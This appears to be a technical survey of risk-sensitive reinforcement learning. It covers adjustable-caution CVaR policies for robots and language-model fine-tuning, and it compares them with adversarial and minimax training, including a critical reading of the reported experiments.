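*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang et al., 2019) introduced WCPG, an early method for training one policy whose caution can be adjusted at deployment. Its critic predicts only the mean and variance of the return and calculates CVaR as if returns were normally distributed. The actor takes the CVaR level α as an input and learns to maximize this CVaR at many values of α.

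Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, used learned quantiles instead of a normal distribution. Their method, RC-DSAC, trains a wheeled robot to follow waypoints without hitting obstacles:

1. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1, and run an episode with the actor set to that level.
2. Store every step of the episode.
3. For each stored step used in an update, draw a new α.
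4. Train the critic to predict the return quantiles of the policy at that α.
5. Train the actor to choose actions with a high CVaR at the same α.

The critic needs α as an input because the return from an action depends on how carefully the robot drives afterward. Drawing a new α in step 3 is valid because the result of an action does not depend on the α used to choose it. One step of experience can therefore train the networks for every level. When Choi and colleagues kept the original α for updates instead, the robot had more collisions in seven of eight comparisons.

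They tested the trained policy in 500 episodes across 50 new simulated environments. The robot had either a narrow forward view or sparse sensors all around. The table gives collisions per episode, then average reward.

| Policy | Narrow view | Sparse sensors |
|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67, 404 | 0.19, 488 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59, 451 | 0.29, 512 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81, 452 | 0.42, 508 |
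| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15, 459 | 0.55, 505 |
| SAC, which ignores risk | 1.76, 477 | 1.62, 492 |

With sparse sensors, collisions fell steadily as α fell. With the narrow view, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced reward by about 50 points without measurably improving safety. Even at α = 1, where RC-DSAC is risk-neutral, it had far fewer collisions than SAC, so part of its advantage must come from something other than caution.

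Training one policy for all levels did not seem to make it worse at any one of them. Policies that Choi and colleagues trained only for α = 0.25 had 1.05 and 0.76 collisions per episode, more than RC-DSAC at that level. On a real robot in an office, RC-DSAC had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75, while SAC had five. But each of these counts comes from only two runs.

RC-DSAC, like DSAC, reapplies CVaR in every state, so setting α to 0.25 does not maximize the average return over the worst quarter of episodes. An operator can use α to adjust caution but needs to measure its effect.

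Schneider and colleagues used an adjustable risk input on a four-legged robot in 2024. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schneider's group varied the risk parameter during training, and that the resulting behavior ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

### Does theory rule out a universal policy?

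Godbout and Durand's limit applies to policies whose only inputs are the current state and the running risk level. It does not rule out the policies described here, which receive the starting α throughout the episode and so can act differently even when the running level is the same.

A policy conditioned only on α and the current state can still fall short of the best static CVaR, because the best action may also depend on the rewards received so far.

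### One language model for many risk levels

Liu and colleagues use risk conditioning to fine-tune language models. The model writes a response Y to a prompt x, and an automatic scorer gives it a reward r. The return is

G = r(x, Y) − β ln( π(Y | x, α) / π₀(Y | x) ),

where π₀ is the original model and β sets the penalty for departing from it. The objective is

max over π of E[ CVaR of G at level α ],

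where the expectation is over prompts and risk levels.

CVaR here is computed over different responses to the same prompt. The objective then takes an ordinary average over prompts, so a prompt that usually leads to harmful responses gets no extra weight. Tracking past rewards is not a problem, because the scorer gives its reward only at the end of a response and the model's input includes everything it has written so far.

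The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula needs a different threshold for each prompt and each level. Liu and colleagues train a small second network, η(x, α), to predict it. The two networks together maximize

E[ η(x, α) − (1/α)(η(x, α) − G)⁺ ].

Each response that scores above the threshold raises the threshold by one unit, and each response that scores below lowers it by 1/α − 1 units, so the threshold settles where a fraction α of responses fall below it. The policy update gives all responses above the threshold the same credit and gives those below it less, in proportion to their shortfall.

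Each update uses 8 prompts with 32 responses each and draws α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Liu and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though this point may be only a local optimum.

### How the model receives α

They compared three ways to give the model its risk level. The simplest adds a sentence to the prompt that names α and explains it. The other two leave the original weights fixed and add five sets of small corrections, either to the final layer or to the attention layers, which combine information from different words. A small network turns α into five mixing weights m₁ to m₅ that sum to 1, and the model uses

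W = W₀ + m₁Δ₁ + … + m₅Δ₅,

where W₀ is an original weight matrix and each Δ is a learned correction.

Both kinds of correction worked better than the prompt, and correcting the attention layers worked slightly better than correcting the final layer. In a model with 70 million parameters, correcting the attention layers added 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

With only one set of corrections, the average score on a harm-avoidance task fell by 8%. Liu and colleagues treat this as a test of capacity, but it also shows what happens when a policy trains on many levels of caution without being able to tell them apart. A single mixing weight must always equal 1, so α has no effect on that model.

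### Levels between the training levels

Suppose the policy's CVaR is within ε of the best at every training level. Liu and colleagues prove that at any level in between, it is within

ε + 2Lh

of the best, where h is the largest gap between neighboring training levels and L limits how fast CVaR can change with α. The proof moves to a nearby training level and back. The best achievable CVaR changes by at most Lh on the way, the policy falls short by at most ε there, and the policy's own CVaR changes by at most Lh on the return.

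The bound guarantees nothing for the levels they used. If R is the range of possible returns, L is at least R divided by the lowest level, 0.1, which is 10R. With h = 0.2, the term 2Lh is then at least 4R, but no policy can fall short of the best by more than R. Reducing this term to a tenth of R would take more than 160 training levels between 0.1 and 0.9.

The theorem also assumes that the policy changes smoothly with α, but the best behavior may switch abruptly. The delivery robot should switch from Short to Middle at α = 0.5, where each route has a CVaR of 60. A policy that changes smoothly must choose between the routes at random near that level. Choosing each route half the time has a CVaR of only 48, because the worst half of runs then includes failures on both routes and none of Short's successes.

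Any claim that the policy works between its training levels therefore depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues tested the policy at four levels not used in training. The table gives the CVaR of the 70-million-parameter model's scores at two of these levels, and higher is better.

| Policy | Avoiding harm, α = 0.2 | Avoiding harm, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
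| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate policy for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One policy, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One policy, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Mixed outputs of two policies | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matched separate policies trained for the exact risk level tested. Another language model rated the separate policies' responses safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons, so sharing one model across levels reduces safety slightly at most.

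On the harm task, though, the policy trained only at α = 0.1 did almost as well as the adjustable policy at every level. The same was true on a third task, avoiding toxic text. The adjustable policy did much better only on film reviews at α = 0.8, and even that gain of 0.11 was within the variation between training runs.

The last row of the table shows why averaging two existing policies is a poor substitute. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of the time, a bold one answers directly 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced response 1% of the time. Mixing their outputs equally with the method Liu and colleagues tested gives a balanced response only about 5% of the time.

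Repeating the experiments with models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters led to the same conclusions. But on the harm task, all 20 scores for the policies trained at one level are exactly 0.05 higher for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the smallest model, and 0.11 or 0.12 higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the larger models add little independent support.

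### Does behavior change in the right direction?

Liu and colleagues gave the smallest model different values of α and measured the worst fifth of its responses each time. On the harm task, the score stayed near 8.5 for α from 0.12 to 0.22, then fell steadily to 6.1 at 0.46. The model therefore becomes less cautious as α rises, but not at an even rate.

A separate test covered levels outside the training range. A model trained only at α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 scored 9.01 at α = 0.8, compared with 9.19 for the model trained on the full range. The difference is within the variation between runs.

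This test extrapolated only toward less caution. None of the tests used an α below 0.1, the range that matters most to a user who wants extra safety. With 32 responses per prompt, a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses rarely appears in training, so nothing suggests that setting α to 0.001 would prevent it.

### Adjusting α during operation

The right level can change within an episode, for example when a robot moves from open ground to a narrow passage. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set α at every step according to how unfamiliar the state is. Their method, ARA, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate in states the agent has visited often and poor elsewhere. If u is the current copying error divided by its running average,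 then

α = e^(−u).

At an average error α is 0.37, and at three times the average it is 0.05.

Schubert and colleagues motivate this with a gridworld where wind can turn the agent toward lava. They trained in one wind and tested a range of fixed risk levels α in others. The best level was 0.5 in a stronger wind, 0.1 in a north wind and 0.9 in an east wind, and they conclude that a designer could not easily guess it. But each failure rate comes from only 100 episodes. Even if α had no effect, the best and worst of ten levels would differ by about 14 percentage points by chance in the north wind, which is more than the observed difference of 11.

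The robot experiments by Schubert and colleagues are stronger evidence. The researchers changed the friction and mass of two simulated robots by up to 20% in each episode. Among the fixed levels, 0.25 was best for the four-legged "ant" and 0.75 for the one-legged hopper. ARA beat every fixed level on the ant by at least 14% and matched the best one on the hopper. Across their tasks, the researchers report failure rates up to seven times lower with ARA than with fixed levels.

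Schubert and colleagues argue that ARA needs much less data than RC-DSAC, but Choi and colleagues trained RC-DSAC on the same number of episodes as its competitors. A more important difference is that ARA responds to unfamiliarity, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, so it can set a high α in a state that is familiar but dangerous because of chance. Schubert and colleagues expect agents to avoid dangerous states, which would keep those states unfamiliar, but an agent can't avoid them if the only route to the goal is risky.

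Other rules lower α when an obstacle is near or set it from the spread of the worst predicted returns. Zhang and colleagues compared both with fixed levels of α on a simulated boat that had to avoid obstacles and currents it could not see. The table gives success rates on the hardest of three settings, with 150 layouts. PAIQN is their own method.

| How the boat chooses actions | IQN | PAIQN |
|---|---|---|
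| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 17% | 9% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 43% | 83% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 67% | 81% |
| Mean, α = 1 | 73% | 83% |
| α from tail spread | 65% | 72% |
| α from obstacle distance | 74% | 80% |
| Worst plausible weighting | No test | 87% |

For both methods, the lowest α gave by far the worst results. The IQN boat trained as a risk-neutral agent, and α affected only its choice of actions afterward. Its quantiles estimate the returns from one cautious choice followed by risk-neutral ones, but it keeps making cautious choices. In the easiest setting, its few successful trips at α = 0.25 took 83 seconds on average, compared with 35 at α = 1. Training with α as an input, as Choi and colleagues do, is meant to prevent this mismatch.

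### A set of weightings instead of one level

PAIQN weights the return quantiles at random when it chooses actions early in training, which makes it explore more varied behavior. These weights become uniform as training proceeds. In use, it gives each action the score

min over w of Σ wₖZₖ(s, a), where KL(w, uniform) ≤ ρ,

with Zₖ standing for 64 predicted quantiles and w for their weights. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to avoid choosing a single risk level.

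But the score is the EVaR of the predicted return at α = e^(−ρ), so ρ is a risk level. For the boat, ρ is 0.005, so α is 0.995. If returns are normally distributed, this puts the score about a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean, roughly where CVaR at α = 0.95 would be. The rule is therefore very close to maximizing the mean.

Its advantage over maximizing the mean was four percentage points, or six of the 150 layouts. The change in training raised success more, from 73% to 83% at α = 1. On a simulated indoor drone, the worst-case weighting added only 0.3 percentage points to PAIQN's 84%.

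### Choosing among policies that already exist

A new danger may also appear that no setting of α describes, such as an area that becomes off limits after training. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *TRAM*, start with a library of policies trained without regard to risk and never update them. At each step, their method gives every policy j and action a the score

Qⱼ(s, a) − cρⱼ,

and takes the action with the highest score. Qⱼ is the expected return on the new task if policy j takes over after that action. The risk ρⱼ depends on where policy j spends its time, for instance how much of it is in the forbidden area. The weight c sets the level of caution.

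Suppose one policy has a value of 100 and spends 20% of its time near a hazard, while another has a value of 90 and spends 2% there. If ρ is that share of time and a policy's score is its value minus cρ, the policies score 90 and 89 at c = 50, so the robot follows the first. At c = 100 they score 80 and 88, so it follows the second. Unlike CVaR, this kind of caution works in a deterministic simulator, because it does not depend on randomness in the return.

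Chehade and colleagues bound how far the average return can fall below the best possible, but the bound weakens as c grows, and they do not guarantee that risk stays below a limit. For example, one policy might pass a hazard safely on the left and another on the right, but switching between them could lead straight through it. The library must also already contain the cautious behavior, because the method can only recombine existing policies. In their tests, from gridworlds to language models, the method reduced risk while preserving reward.

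### Who sets the level?

All of these methods still require someone to choose how cautious to be. ARA's designer chooses the formula that turns unfamiliarity into α, Zhang and colleagues chose ρ by testing it on separate layouts, and TRAM's operator chooses c. Liu and colleagues say they have not solved how to choose α for a given use, and suggest that future work might estimate it from people's choices.

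An adjustable level also creates a new risk because a user can raise α to make a model less careful. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend that operators restrict users to a tested range, log their choices and keep separate safety filters.

Their results suggest that for some tasks, an operator could fix α instead of letting users adjust it. On the harm task, raising the input from 0.22 to 0.42 lowered the score on the worst fifth of responses from 8.5 to 6.5. But at α = 0.4, the adjustable model's CVaR was only 0.03 higher than that of the policy trained at α = 0.1, so an operator would lose almost nothing there by fixing α at 0.1.

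## What do experiments show when risk objectives and adversarial training are compared?

The available comparisons show that risk-averse training can help with disturbances it was not designed for, and that the benefit of minimax training depends heavily on how well the adversary learns. But these comparisons change more than the training objective, such as the learning algorithm or the information the policy receives about the disturbance. The clearest experiment would use the same learning algorithm and amount of data to train one policy to maximize CVaR and another against a learned adversary, then test both with changed masses, friction, noise or attacks.

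### CVaR policies under random noise

Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared CVaR policies with a policy trained to maximize the mean return. Their critic represents the return distribution by 51 samples, and the actor maximizes the average of the lowest ones. The policies controlled three simulated running robots (BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d). After training, they added random noise to the motor commands at four strengths, including zero. They did five training runs for each risk level, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

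On BipedalWalker, every CVaR policy had a higher average return than the mean-trained policy at every noise strength. The best risk level on HalfCheetah was α = 0.9, which is only mildly risk-averse. On Walker2d, where the mean-trained policy was the most sensitive to noise, the best level was α = 0.5. (Singh and colleagues number the levels in reverse, so their 0.1 is α = 0.9 here.)

These gains also appeared without noise, so protection against noise cannot explain all of them. Since the policies and the physics of HalfCheetah and Walker2d were deterministic, any spread in the critic's samples for those robots must have come from learning errors. The CVaR objective probably helped by steering the actor away from actions whose value the critic had not learned well.

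Random noise is also an easier test than an attack, because pushes in different directions partly cancel out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that risk-sensitive policies resist random deviations such as sensor noise but could still fail when an algorithm designs the disturbance. Singh and colleagues did not test their policies against an attacker or compare them with minimax training.

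### Steering a diffusion model toward bad trajectories

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* does include a minimax baseline. Its method, AD-RRL, uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Here the data are short trajectories, and training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store what happens.
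2. Train the diffusion model on these data, along with a second network that predicts a trajectory's return.
3. Generate ten-step trajectories from real starting states, steering them toward low returns.
4. Improve the policy on the generated trajectories with an ordinary actor-critic.

Without steering, denoising step i draws from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. Steering moves the mean to

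μᵢ − cᵢΣᵢgᵢ, with cᵢ = √( 2 ln(1/α) / (N gᵢᵀΣᵢgᵢ) ),

where gᵢ is the gradient of the predicted return and N is the number of denoising steps. A smaller α allows a larger shift. The formula comes from the dual form of CVaR. AD-RRL divides the adversary's budget of 1/α evenly, so each denoising step gets (1/α)^(1/N).

CVaR allows a trajectory to become at most 1/α times as likely. The proof that the steering stays within this limit has a gap, because it checks only the center of the shifted distribution. The ratio of two normal densities with different centers keeps growing farther out, so some trajectories exceed the limit.

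The formula limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each shift contributes cᵢ²gᵢᵀΣᵢgᵢ/2 = ln(1/α)/N, so the N steps add up to −ln α, the same limit that EVaR uses. The adversary in AD-RRL can therefore be more pessimistic than CVaR's at the same α. The limit also covers only ten steps at a time, so it resets many times during a long episode.

A learned model gives the adversary more options than a deterministic simulator would, because the diffusion model is inexact and assigns some probability to transitions that the simulator never produces. Steering can make those transitions more common.

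The experiments used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 1.5 million training steps and five runs per method. The baselines were:

- PolyGRAD, the diffusion method that AD-RRL builds on, without steering
- M2TD3, a minimax method that trains against the worst physical parameters in a given range
- DR-PPO, which draws the physical parameters at random (domain randomization)
- CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method
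- PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that ignore risk

The table gives average returns with the original physics.

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 | 1,000 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 | 1,000 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 | 635 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.8 | 1,000 |
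| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 | 980 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 | 1,000 |
| TRPO | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 | −6.2 | 961 |

The comparison with PolyGRAD best isolates the effect of steering, which caused no clear loss of ordinary performance. Much of AD-RRL's lead over the other methods seems to come from the diffusion model, since PolyGRAD also beat them on the first four tasks. The most direct comparison of a CVaR method with a minimax one is between CPPO and M2TD3. CPPO scored higher on three tasks and M2TD3 on two, but they use different learning algorithms, so the scores are weak evidence of which objective is better.

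The researchers then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. In most of these tests, AD-RRL's average return matched or exceeded that of every baseline. On the hopper, PolyGRAD did slightly better than AD-RRL with the original physics, but its return fell more when the physics changed. AD-RRL's return also fell under extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart under the pendulum. These results are all average returns, so they do not show whether the worst episodes improved.

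M2TD3 and DR-PPO had an advantage in these tests because they trained on a range of physical parameters, while AD-RRL trained only on the default values. But a wide range can make training harder. The hopper's mass varied from 0.5 to 6.5 for domain randomization, and M2TD3 never learned a good hopper policy, even with twice as much data.

The extra data helped M2TD3 overtake AD-RRL on the walker when the physics changed. With more training, DR-PPO became less robust on the hopper and the walker, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

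Comparing methods after equal numbers of simulator steps also favors AD-RRL, because it needs far more computation per step. AD-RRL took almost four days on a data-center GPU, while M2TD3 took two to three and a half hours on a laptop and CPPO took half an hour.

### Training against the worst few adversaries

The results of minimax training vary with the design of the adversary, so M2TD3's failure on the hopper does not show that minimax training generally performs badly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROLAH, which trains ten adversaries that push the robot, as in RARL. In each round, ROLAH finds the three adversaries that lower the policy's return most, trains them further, and then trains the policy on its average return against the worst three.

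If the ten adversaries were fixed and equally likely, this average would be a CVaR over adversaries at α = 0.3. Dong and colleagues intend the average to keep one unlikely attack from dominating training. But the adversaries also learn. If all ten learned perfectly, they could all use the most harmful attack, and the average would equal the ordinary worst case. The method can reduce over-conservatism only while the adversaries remain imperfect or different from each other.

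Training against several adversaries is also less likely to miss a serious weakness. If a randomly drawn adversary has a 10% chance of being nearly as harmful as the worst one, a group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one such adversary, and a group of 29 has a 95% chance.

Dong and colleagues used ten seeds to compare ROLAH with ordinary training, RARL and RAP, which trains against all ten adversaries equally. For the attack test, they froze each policy and trained new adversaries against it. Each table cell gives the normalized returns without a disturbance, with random action noise, and under the attack.

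| Robot | Ordinary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78, 0.71, 0.42 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.54 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.77, 0.59, 0.16 | 0.72, 0.76, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.87, 0.76, 0.52 |
| Walker | 0.85, 0.78, 0.36 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.68 |

ROLAH did best under attack on all three robots and lost almost no performance without a disturbance. RARL was hardly better than ordinary training under attack on the half-cheetah and the walker, although it had trained against the same kind of force. ROLAH also had the best results on the hopper and the half-cheetah when Dong and colleagues varied mass and friction together.

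The hopper's return under attack was 0.84 when the researchers updated only the worst three of the ten adversaries in each round, but 0.63 when they updated all ten.

The choice of learning algorithm mattered about as much. The table's results use TRPO. With PPO, RARL scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88 on the hopper, matching or beating ROLAH's 0.97, 0.88 and 0.87. A comparison between one CVaR method and one version of RARL could therefore give a different result with another learning algorithm.

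### Forces, masses and the limits of transfer

More recent evidence about minimax baselines comes from Lee and Lee's ratio method, which rewards the adversary for causing a high cost with little force. The table shows average costs on their single pendulum, where lower is better. The last column gives each method's highest cost across the combinations of cart and pole masses.

| Training | Original pendulum | Constant push of 6 | Worst masses |
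|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Ratio method | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Training with random masses gave the best result when the masses changed but the worst under a strong push. It had an advantage in the changed-mass test because its training masses covered those in the test. RARL's adversary helped little on this easy task.

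On the double pendulum, the ratio method had a cost of 0.08 without a disturbance, compared with 0.91 for the next best method, random forces. Under a constant push of 4 units, it fell in 8% of episodes, while the other methods in the main comparison fell in 54% to 100%. A well-regulated adversary can therefore improve both ordinary performance and robustness. However, the ratio method was less robust outside its training range, falling in 78% of episodes under a push of 6 units.

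Lee and Lee included no risk-sensitive method. Their pendulum tasks would also be a poor test of CVaR because the dynamics are deterministic and the starting positions vary by at most 0.01.

### Adding risk aversion to the game

RARL maximizes the average return against its adversary, so a rare crash counts only through its effect on that average. Wu and colleagues cite this as a reason RARL can fail to avoid catastrophes. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) therefore makes the policy risk-averse and the adversary risk-seeking. It measures risk by the variance of value estimates across an ensemble. The policy, which drives a simulated car, avoids actions with high variance, and the adversary looks for them.

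Unlike CVaR, this measure mainly reflects a lack of data and also penalizes unexpectedly good estimates. Pan and colleagues tested the drivers without attacks, with random attacks and with a trained attacker. They reported the reward for catastrophes separately from those for distance and progress, so readers can see whether a driver with a good average still crashes.

### Protecting the tail when the model is wrong

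Another hybrid keeps CVaR as the objective but lets an adversary choose the transition model first. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study this problem. In terms of returns, it is

max over π, min over P̃ of CVaR(Z) under P̃,

where P̃ is any model in the uncertainty set. If the real probabilities can be up to k times the modeled ones, and CVaR's adversary can multiply them again by 1/α, the combined limit is k/α. Ni and Lai conclude that the designer can simply maximize ordinary CVaR at level α/k.

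This works for the delivery robot, which faces only one random event. Suppose the designer wants a high CVaR at α = 0.4 even if failures are twice as common as assumed. On the Middle route, the failure rate could then be 10%, and CVaR at 0.4 would be

(0.1 × (−30) + 0.3 × 70) / 0.4 = 45.

That is also Middle's CVaR at α = 0.2 under the original 5% rate.

But Ni and Lai apply the limit k to each transition, and errors compound over an episode. If an episode has ten steps that each lose 1 with probability 0.1, the mean loss over the worst 20% of episodes is 2.4. If the true probability is 0.2 at every step, so that k = 2, the mean loss over the worst 40% is 3.2. For α = 0.4, using α/k = 0.2 therefore doesn't provide the intended protection. The rule is correct only if k limits the likelihood ratio of the whole trajectory.

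Ni and Lai also rely on the value iteration of Chow and colleagues, which can choose the wrong policy. They tested their method on the same kind of obstacle grid as Chow and colleagues, with α = 0.48 and an allowed model error of k = 2. The path was longer than when they allowed no model error, but they describe it as closer to the obstacles. They show pictures of the paths but do not count collisions or compare the method with minimax training, so the experiment does not establish that the policy was safer.

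### When the adversary corrupts the feedback

An adversary can also corrupt the feedback that a learner uses to estimate the reward. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, a person compares the agent's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory after each episode, and the learner receives these judgments instead of numerical rewards. An adversary may reverse up to C of the judgments over K episodes. The learner estimates the reward from the judgments and plans to maximize static CVaR.

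A false judgment does most harm when it concerns a kind of trajectory the learner knows little about. The method therefore gives such comparisons less weight, and it sets the weight before seeing the judgment. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, its bound on total regret is proportional to

√(K/α) + C/α.

Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the second by 5. The second grows faster because a false judgment can distort the reward of trajectories in the tail, and CVaR weights those trajectories by up to 1/α. Lowering α to guard against bad outcomes can therefore make a learner more sensitive to corrupted feedback.

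The test was a two-step problem with nine options and four outcomes, at α = 0.2. Over 6,000 episodes with 20 reversed judgments, the weighted learner's average regret under four kinds of attack was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that gave all comparisons equal weight. The weighted learner had lower regret in all ten trials of every attack. When it also had to estimate the transition probabilities, its regret rose to about 3,600, compared with about 6,000 for the equal-weight version.

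A third version did not account for corruption and sometimes had lower regret than the other two. However, with known transition probabilities and 80 reversed judgments, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in every trial. All three versions optimized CVaR, so the experiment does not show whether the same attack would do less harm to a learner that maximizes the mean.

### Which tests favor one side?

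An attack test favors minimax training if the attacker acts on the robot in the same way as the training adversary did, as in the experiments of Dong and colleagues. A deterministic simulator also favors minimax training. Tasks with random penalties and a known model favor CVaR training, especially if the score is CVaR. The CVaR policy has then trained on both the penalties and the score used in the test, while the minimax policy may have trained against forces that never occur in it.

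None of these experiments compares static CVaR with minimax training using the same learner, and none of the tests with changed mass or friction reports the CVaR of the return. For learning from fixed data, Rigter and colleagues come closer to such a comparison by testing 1R2R against RAMBO, which trains a pessimistic model, but 1R2R uses nested risk, not static CVaR. The table therefore combines results from different experiments with conclusions drawn from the objectives themselves.

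| | CVaR objective | Minimax training |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How much more likely any whole trajectory can become (at most 1/α times, for static CVaR) | The size of a force or the range of a parameter, usually at every step |
| Events covered | Bad outcomes that the training model can produce | Anything the adversary can cause, including events the simulator never produces by itself |
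| Stability | Learning can stall when the worst episodes are equally bad, and errors in the predicted tail can mislead the actor | The adversary can learn too fast, and alternating updates can make the system unstable |
| Sample cost | Rises as α falls, because fewer episodes are in the tail | Includes experience for training one or more adversaries |
| Performance without disturbances | From a gain to a large loss, depending on the task and α | From a gain to failure to learn the task, depending on the adversary and the learner |
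| Adjustability | One policy can take α as an input | A new force limit usually requires new training |
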